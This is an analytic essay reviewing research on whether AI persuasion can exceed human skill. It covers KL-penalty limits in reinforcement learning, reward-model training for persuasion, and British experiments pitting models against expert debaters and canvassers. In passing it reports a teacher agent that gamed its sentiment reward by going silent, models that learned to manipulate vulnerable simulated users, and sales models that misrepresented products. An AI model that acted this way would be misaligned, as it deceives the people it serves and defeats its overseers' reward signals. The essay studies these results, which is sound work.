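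Each version's score had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the scores do not prove that Diplodocus beats the best humans. The agents' actual moves were also only very loosely tied to human play. At λ = 0.0001, raising a move's expected score by a tenth of a percentage point multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 22,000.

The result still counts against the idea that anchoring a program to human behaviour limits it to human skill. The anchor seems to have helped. DORA, a program that learned entirely from games against itself, scored 13% in the same tournament, because habits that work among copies of itself do not suit human partners. Jacob and colleagues found something similar in chess and Go when they added search to a model of human play. With some settings, the combined program won more than 90% of games against the original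 model and also predicted human moves more accurately. A persuader depends on human conventions even more than a Diplomacy player does, so a moderate penalty might make it more persuasive by keeping it from sounding strange.

Diplomacy is only an analogy for persuasion. The game has exact rules and an exact score, so a program can learn from the results of repeated games against itself. A program learning to persuade has no simulator of a human listener that is nearly as accurate, so it has to learn from predicted reactions or from slow, noisy measurements of real people. The tournament also tested planning and coordination without conversation, and Cicero's record suggests that a program can win at Diplomacy without being especially persuasive.

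### Closeness to an imitation of people

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a reference model, which only imitates the people whose writing it learned from. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to the reference model and still behave very differently from those people. Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitation therefore doesn't carry over to a model trained further with reinforcement learning, even under a KL penalty.

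In their counterexample, a trusted person never performs some act, the imitator performs it with probability ε/2, where ε is a small number, and the new model copies the imitator exactly.

The new model's divergence from the imitator is then zero. The person's divergence from the imitator is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, so the imitation is excellent by pretraining's standard. But the new model's divergence from the person is infinite, because the new model sometimes does things the person never does.

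Suppose a careful fundraiser never invents a statistic, but a model trained on her letters invents one in every 200 letters. Her letters diverge from the model's by only 0.005 nats. If invented statistics bring in more money, reinforcement learning can train the model to put one in every letter, which moves it ln 200, or about 5.3, nats from the original model. The penalty depends only on that distance, so it doesn't reflect the fact that she would never invent a statistic.

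Cohen and colleagues' main theorem describes how an ideal imitator would behave in an unfamiliar situation. This imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the behaviour it has seen, and gives more weight to shorter programs. A program that describes the trusted people well can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximising the reward when a certain event first happens. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until that event, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the altered program gets about a millionth of the original's weight. A model can then switch to the reward-maximising behaviour with a penalty of about 14 nats.

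Under the theorem, after any event that has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the highest reward that the imitator's predictions allow, while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound grows with the length of the shortest descriptions of the reward, the event and a number that sets the target. It does not depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the new behaviour lasts, and it depends only indirectly on how much they demonstrated. More demonstrations leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extraordinarily slowly.

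The theorem assumes an imitator that is impossible to compute and that real language models resemble only loosely. It shows that a high-reward policy exists within the bound, but not that training will find it. The safety conclusion also assumes that a nearly maximal reward is bad for people. For persuasion, that would mean the most effective way to change minds is manipulative, which may be true for some audiences and some measures of success.

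Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment that happens to resemble persuasion. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it more when a student's replies sounded more positive. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, and the researchers capped its total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program that measured sentiment scored an empty reply as neutral, a safe 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. Another model rated the untrained teacher's transcripts above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the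 time.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would go this way, which would put even the 10-nat agent more than 10 nats from human behaviour. They also found that with the same total KL budget, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so a developer who looks only at the average KL divergence per token would miss the change. The experiment is good evidence that a tight KL limit does not keep behaviour human, but it is poor evidence that the limit leaves room for superhuman persuasion, because the agent found a flaw in the scoring.

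Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the demonstrators never do something, a model close to this imitator will almost certainly not do it either. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it would have to ask people for help when its explanations conflicted. It also wouldn't rule out manipulation by ordinary human methods if the demonstrators had used them.

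### How often developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty. By 2025 several developers had dropped it, mostly when training models to reason about mathematics and code. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the published recipes without a penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept one.

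The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, then continuing the training both with and without the penalty. The penalty pulled the model back towards the reference model until its score on a mathematics competition hardly improved, and the developers left the penalty out of the final recipe.

Developers of larger models now differ in whether and how they use the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and notes that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing it from the reasoning stage of training to speed up improvement. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model, then removed it because it would "unnecessarily restrict further exploration". These developers all publish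 their models' weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may train their models differently.

The trend is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems. In mathematics, a checker can verify answers, so the reward has few errors for a model to exploit. Reward models that learn from human preferences are less reliable, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical for them. A developer who trained a model to persuade by rewarding predicted shifts of opinion would have the same reason to keep the penalty. That reason would be much weaker if the developer could cheaply measure real shifts of opinion.

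Even where developers keep the penalty, it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of the penalty coefficient, β, for tasks with a checkable answer and treats 1 as a severe stress test. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the exact solution at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by only e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.04, the factor is about 70 billion. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, according to *ARMOR*, and at that value the factor has 435 digits.

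These factors describe the end point of training, which real training doesn't reach, so they are a poor guide to what a coefficient does during training. The same coefficient of 0.001 that would permit almost anything in theory was enough to hold back the Skywork model. The effect also depends on how the penalty is coded. Shah and colleagues show that a common implementation in the popular training method GRPO does not optimise the intended objective. In another version, the penalty contributes zero on average to the model's updates, so it should behave like no penalty at all, and in their tests it made some training runs unstable.

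A developer can also keep the penalty but move the reference model, by periodically freezing the improved model and using it as the reference for the next round of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its optimum, doing this i times has the same result as dividing the original β by i. Suppose rewards follow a normal curve and each round ends 2 nats from its own reference model. Each round then raises the average reward by 2σ, so after five rounds the model has gained 10σ and is 50 nats from the original reference model.

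### AI-written text in the reference model

The penalty could keep a model near human text only if the reference model had learned from human text, but that is becoming less true. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million webpages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. They corrected for errors in the AI-detection software, including how often it flagged pages from before 2022.

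The share of AI writing ranged from about 12% on the best-connected sites to 27% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages. It was also higher on .com addresses than on .gov and .edu ones, so advertising and sales copy may contain more AI writing than the average page.

The share of AI-written text in a model's training data could be much lower than 24%. That figure includes pages that AI only edited. Developers also use older copies of the web, from before AI writing was common, and filter what they collect. GLM-5's developers, for example, tried to keep AI-generated text out of part of their pretraining data.

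Developers then add AI-written text on purpose. GLM-5 learned from synthetic long documents and records of AI agents at work before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits nearly all of that model's gains from later training to better synthetic tasks and practice environments. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues had their model generate solutions, kept the shortest correct ones, and retrained the original model on them. The usual reference model has already been through some training of this sort, so it can be far from human writing before the penalty applies.

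None of this by itself makes the reference model more persuasive. The text matters more when it comes from a model that has already become good at a task through reinforcement learning, because a model that imitates it then learns skills that no human demonstrated.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. In the final stage, its developers trained a single model to minimise its KL divergence from more than ten of these specialists, using each mainly for its own subject. If one specialist were trained to persuade, using measured changes of opinion, the same procedure would penalise the final model for being less persuasive than that specialist.

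## What larger models and training on measured persuasion add

Researchers have already used measured changes of opinion to make models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence, from three experiments on 76,977 British adults. Participants held text conversations with 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of positions on 707 political issues. The persuasive effect is again the shift in opinion compared with a control group. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

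Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its instructions and its training, so they could tell what each change added to persuasiveness. Because they included no human persuaders, the results show what makes a model more persuasive, but not whether it is more persuasive than people.

### Copying the best conversations or choosing the best reply

The second experiment compared imitating persuasive conversations with selecting replies by their predicted effect. For imitation, the researchers trained models to reproduce about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, but on a small, chosen set of examples. For selection, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict opinion shifts, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn.

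The researchers tried both methods on two versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Using a reward model to choose the replies predicted to persuade best raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points on average. Fine-tuning on the best conversations added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. This made the 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

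The gain required only a small departure from the original model. Best-of-12 sampling makes no reply more than 12 times as likely as before, and its KL divergence from the original model is at most about 1.6 nats per turn, or about 11 nats over seven turns. A KL penalty loose enough to permit 11 nats per conversation would have permitted the whole gain. If persuasiveness is normally distributed across conversations, its standard deviation must be at least roughly half a point for a divergence of 11 nats to produce a gain of 2.32 points.

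Copying successful conversations probably helped so little because a large shift in opinion reflects the listener more than the persuader. Suppose opinion changes have a standard deviation of 2 points from differences in persuasion quality and 20 points from differences between listeners. The most successful tenth of conversations would then beat the average by about 35 points, but only about a third of a point would come from better persuasion, so a model that copied them perfectly would gain only that much. Best-of-12 sampling avoids this problem because it compares 12 replies to the same listener at the same point in the conversation.

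A smaller experiment points the other way. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues:

1. The model learned from web pages that promote conspiracy theories, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade.
2. It learned to imitate arguments from an earlier persuasion experiment by Anthropic.
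3. It learned from pairs of those arguments to prefer the one that had moved readers further.

The second stage raised the average shift from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's agreement scale. The third stage, which selects by result, left it at about 0.18.

This is weak evidence for imitation. The comparison model had just learned from conspiracy pages, so the second stage may mainly have taught it to write a clear argument. Dalmiere and colleagues also note that the pairs came from the same arguments the model had already learned to imitate, which left less for the third stage to teach. In their experiment, texts by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, changed readers' views no more than neutral texts did, although GPT-4 has been persuasive in other experiments.

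The reward model helped less with models that their developers had already trained heavily, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. It added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, where it chose among 20 replies, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. They also had the models write all the candidate replies for a turn under the same instructions, and expect that varying the instructions would work better.

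### Training on clicks and likes

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites the text of their ads. Its early models learned by imitating ads rewritten by a larger language model and by hired writers. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models further on what users had clicked.

The researchers started with past campaigns in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. They trained a reward model on pairs of these texts to predict which one would get the higher click rate. They then used the reward model to train the ad-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty and a length penalty.

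A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly gave about 35,000 American advertisers either the imitation model or the click-trained one. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, so they seem to have liked its suggestions more.

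Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model on each ad's click rate by itself. It was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because a click rate depends so much on the product, the picture and the audience. As with the political conversations, a model seems to learn much more from results when it can compare two messages in the same circumstances.

The test measured clicks rather than changes in belief, and it did not compare either model with a human copywriter. The training was also limited, because the model learned from one batch of past ads and never from reactions to its own. Jiang and colleagues think repeated rounds of training could let a model try formats that do not appear in the past data. This trial and error would take the model furthest from imitation.

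Likes on social media can serve the same purpose. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected 1.57 million pairs of similar posts from Twitter. The posts in each pair came from the same company account within 45 days, but one had more likes. Most language models were barely better than chance at picking the more popular post. Small models trained to turn the less popular post into the more popular one became more persuasive than models 13 to 100 times their size, though some of the tests relied on automatic judges. Training on measured results evidently taught the small models something that the larger models had not learned from much of the internet.

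### Practising on simulated listeners

Few persuaders have as much data on how people react as Facebook does. Some sceptics argue that AI systems will stay socially clumsy because they get almost no practice at influencing people and good practice data would be very expensive. An AI system can instead practise cheaply on another language model that plays the listener.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters this way. Each practice conversation works as follows:

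1. A second model plays a listener with a hidden profile, such as someone who resists any pressure however good the argument.
2. After each exchange, the software makes a copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener model, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before.
3. The software reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy. The persuader earns a reward for any move towards "yes" since the previous turn.
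4. At the end, the persuader earns 3 points for full acceptance and loses 3 for a refusal, with smaller amounts for outcomes in between. Another model adjusts the total according to how well the persuader argued.

The persuader trained with feedback at every turn won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best untrained model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 25.8%. A persuader trained only on the final outcome and the judge's score reached 35.8%, so the turn-by-turn feedback helped a great deal. All of this training included a KL penalty.

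The persuader learned to ask about the listener's worries first, then offer a concrete plan and ask for a commitment, though nobody had told it to use that order. Refusals stayed near 9%, and the gains came from listeners who would otherwise have ended the conversation undecided.

Training of this kind can also go wrong. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the turn-by-turn reward, full acceptance fell sharply, to 30%, even though the persuader still made listeners just as receptive. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) deals with a related problem, listeners who agree and then back out. Adding a reward for changes of mind made this less common.

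Success with simulated listeners may not carry over to people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and compared their reports with simulated ones. A language model rated how human the listeners seemed, giving real people 80 out of 100 and an ordinary simulated listener 65. A naive persuader also swayed the ordinary simulation too easily. A simulation that tracked a network of related beliefs scored 81, about the same as real people. The choice of simulated listener changed which persuaders ranked highest, so a model trained on simulated listeners could learn tricks that work only on them.

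Still, at least one gain from training on simulated customers has carried over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote pairs of sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the winning pitches and predict the customers' comments. In simulation, the trained model's text was preferred to the original model's about 56% of the time. Real people also preferred it 56% of the time, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training also made the model misrepresent products more often.

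The gain was modest, but it came largely from copying winning pitches, the approach that had failed in the political experiments. It may have worked here because both pitches were tested on the same customers, so a win was better evidence of a good pitch.

### Model size, developers' training and facts

Larger models are generally more persuasive. Across the models in the 2025 political experiments, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasive effect. Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way, the figure was 1.83 points.

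Among the largest models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The next table compares four models from the third experiment. The computing figures are third-party estimates, because the developers do not publish them.

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
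| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. In a direct comparison, they were 3.5 points apart, more than the 3.2 points the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's methods are secret, so the experiment cannot show which part of the training mattered or whether OpenAI meant it to affect persuasion.

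Instructions also made a large difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some strategies from research on persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length.

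An instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the extra 27% came from abilities the model already had. It is therefore risky to infer a model's ceiling from its performance under any one instruction.

Differences in the number of fact-checkable claims seem to account for much of the difference between instructions. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasive effect. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and its claims were less accurate.

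Claim density explains less of the reward model's effect. In the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The rest presumably came from choosing better facts or presenting them better.

### Whether a plateau belongs to the persuader or the audience

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment that seemed to show a ceiling on AI persuasion. In it, 25,982 Americans gave their views on policy issues, most of them after reading a short message by one of 24 language models or by human researchers. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, so each extra point took a much bigger increase in size than the one before. The best models were barely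 more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and none significantly outperformed the human messages.

A logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so the case for a ceiling rested on another finding. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the analysis accounted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores on these basics, so making them larger could not raise those scores. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of roughly 12 points for single messages, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

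The 2025 experiments suggest that the audience did not set that limit, because better methods moved similar listeners much further. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues also used the model, training and instructions to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

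In the later British experiments, ordinary members of the public moved listeners by 4.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved the same kind of listener 8.2 points further, so the public's result was not the audience's limit either.

Persuasion must have some upper limit because an audience can change its views only so much. A listener who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points further. This partly explains why the 15.9-point effect rises to 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

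Listeners also differ in how readily they change their minds. Moore and colleagues sorted their listeners into two groups of similar size. By the end of the conversation, one group had moved about 4 points on average and the other about 44, with most of that larger shift happening early on. The sorting method produces separate groups even when people vary smoothly, so there may not be two distinct types of listener. Still, a moderate average can combine people who barely moved with people who moved a lot.

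A small average effect can hide harm to a few people. If one listener in 50 moves by 50 points and nobody else moves, the average effect is 1 point. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on simulated users' approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

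Some sceptics think persuasion has a low skill ceiling for any persuader. Stronger chess players win consistently because the rules are fixed, but people are unpredictable and become wary when they notice someone trying to influence them. Famous politicians seldom repeat their success in a different setting, and salespeople may succeed more by finding willing customers and making many attempts than by what they say. Others reply that a few people are strikingly persuasive, and that different persuaders succeed with different listeners, so a persuader who could switch between all their approaches would outdo each of them.

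The disagreement is largely about how much better a more skilled persuader could predict which approach will move a given listener. Suppose there are four approaches, and each listener moves 20 points in response to one of them and not at all to the others. A persuader who picks at random gains 5 points on average, one who guesses right half the time gains 10, and one who always guesses right gains 20. The sceptics are right if nothing a persuader can observe would improve the guess.

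The evidence so far somewhat favours them on that, since giving models personal information about their listeners added less than a point in the 2025 experiments. Results from the persuader that learned to ask questions first weakly suggest the opposite, but its listeners were simulated.

A persuader can also improve on average without being able to predict how individuals will respond. The model trained on clicks wrote more effective Facebook ads than the one trained to imitate, even though about 97% of views led to no click and nobody could have predicted which users would click.

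## Tests of AI against skilled human persuaders

Only an experiment that includes human persuaders can show whether a model is more persuasive than humans. For years, the humans in such experiments were mostly crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks and aren't especially skilled at persuasion.

### From crowd workers to experts

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had online participants write arguments of about 250 words in support of 56 claims on unsettled issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated the claim again. The human arguments moved readers furthest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was small enough to be due to chance.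 The model's score was an average over four styles of prompt, so the best of the four must have scored higher. Anthropic noted that its writers were not experts, and that experts might have beaten both the writers and the model.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, recruited eight consultants from American political firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. In a late 2023 test with 4,955 Americans, GPT-4's messages moved readers about 2 to 3 points further than the consultants' did. However, all the consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4 did better only when arguing for right-wing positions, which the consultants presumably disliked.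 On left-wing positions, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. Consultants may also do better work in teams and with weeks to prepare.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants by average score. Raters generally found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing, and no better on evidence or originality. A win does not show that the model changed a listener's mind, although the raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner.

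*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Results varied widely between studies, and back-and-forth conversations persuaded more than single messages when other factors were equal. There were too few studies to say which differences in design mattered. But the tests with online writers and consultants both kept the AI's text to roughly the same length as the humans'.

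### How the British experiments worked

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not limit how much the AI wrote, but tried to give the humans every other advantage. They ran four experiments in Britain from October 2025 to May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They published the results in June as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. In November they revised the paper, retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, updated some figures and added a follow-up survey.

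Participants came to a website during set four-hour windows, when the human persuaders and the AI models were all logged in. Software assigned each arrival at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat. The policy positions in the first three experiments included keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. The two sides took turns, up to ten each, and the participant could leave after the second turn. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

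The control chats were neutral conversations with GPT-4o. People who answer the same question twice may change their answer just because they have had time to think. Subtracting the control group's shift removes these changes.

In the first two experiments, people with a human partner were slightly more likely to drop out than people with an AI partner. The AI was still more persuasive after Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the largest bias this difference could have caused.

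The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard:

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 5.6 |
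| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | A further 8 hours' coaching | 4.1 |

The tournament winners came from a field of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds to persuade a separate pool of listeners. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best, and the other human groups had to argue the same positions. The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned £15.

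Hackenburg and colleagues coached the returning debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. They used the tool in two four-hour sessions. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

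### How far ahead the AI was

The AI persuaders were six general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted them to persuade by concentrating on facts, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 political experiments, and gave them no extra training for the task.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, because some individuals could be much more persuasive than the average. This produced 318 estimates, including two for each of the 43 coached debaters, one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate was 4 points below the AI's average.

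Those estimates pull each person towards the average for their group. Some adjustment is necessary because the random members of the public held only about eight conversations each, so a few stubborn listeners can make a good persuader look bad. But the adjustment could also hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without it, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the usual 5% level. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance.

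People in the same group also differed surprisingly little from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That fits the sceptics' view that skill makes little difference to persuasion, at least among people working in the same way.

The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was largest with listeners who started out against the position. The lead was 8.7 points for a listener at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for one at the 75th.

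In the fourth experiment, which measured donations instead of opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the November revision, the AI's lead was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or nearly 15p per person. In the June version, it was 10.8 points.

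The June version also described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The canvassers raised donations by 6.4 points over the control chats, with a margin of error from zero to almost 13 points, so the true ratio could be much smaller or much larger.

The donation result is still important because earlier work had found that information-heavy conversations are relatively poor at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use one approach, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques in a questionnaire, including helping them plan how to give and building up from small commitments to larger ones.

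However, the amounts were fractions of a pound, and Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that this success may not carry over to ordinary donations. AppcoUK's past donors had given Save the Children an average of £36.50 each from their own money, while participants in the experiment were giving away part of a bonus they had just received.

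### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the elite debaters wrote about 34 words a minute. At that rate, a person would need almost nine minutes to write one of the AI's 294-word replies, and more than 50 minutes to write six. The AI needed less than a second for each. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's lead came from producing more text in a given time. In the second experiment, they removed this advantage from some of the AI persuaders.

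They delayed each reply by a random time that averaged 92 seconds and instructed the models to write about as much as a debater, with a target of 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the instruction every day with the formula

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p).

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the researchers would ask it for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words from then on, to bring its final average to the debaters' 51. The throttled AI's messages averaged about 55 words and 92 seconds.

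The limits eliminated the AI's 4.2-point lead and left it tied with the coached debaters. The debaters were by then writing about 61 words per message, slightly more than the AI.

Participants' ratings suggest that throttling weakened the AI's arguments and informativeness more than its rapport with people. The throttled AI scored about 12 points lower than the ordinary AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned. The drop was about half as large for how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Participants also found the throttled AI more human.

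Throttling the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Each doubling of the number of claims was associated with roughly the same gain in persuasion. After controlling for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no remaining difference between human persuaders and the unthrottled AI. The count includes false claims, which may persuade as well as true ones if the listener doesn't catch them.

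But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 54%, from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The throttled AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but only tied with them. When the analysis includes the throttled conversations, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the margin of error just includes zero. People may therefore persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing it better or tying it more closely to what the listener has said, and the AI makes up for this by making more claims.

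Because the throttle made replies both shorter and slower, the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. Other research suggests that length matters. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a model's arguments to other language models generally became more persuasive as researchers raised the length limit, although very long arguments could lose some of their force. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that instructions to write less can make a model less persuasive.

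### What the tie means for the ceiling

The tie gives some support to the ceiling argument. When both sides wrote the same amount at the same speed, models that had learned largely from human writing did about as well as very well-prepared humans. In the earlier tests with equal lengths, Claude 3 Opus roughly tied with ordinary writers, and GPT-4 roughly tied with political consultants on positions that the consultants probably supported. If models could easily exceed human skill per message, at least one of these models might have been far ahead.

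However, the models tied with increasingly skilled people. In 2024, they tied with paid amateurs writing a single argument, and by 2026 with debating champions who had weeks of notice and a coach. The tasks were too different to show how fast the models improved, but the later result is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling at the level of the average writer. The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, and the throttled AI matched them within the margin of error. That is 5 points more than random members of the public achieved in the first experiment, and nearly 3 points more than the professional canvassers in the third. If human text does set a ceiling on the quality of a message, the ceiling must be near or above the top of the measured human range.

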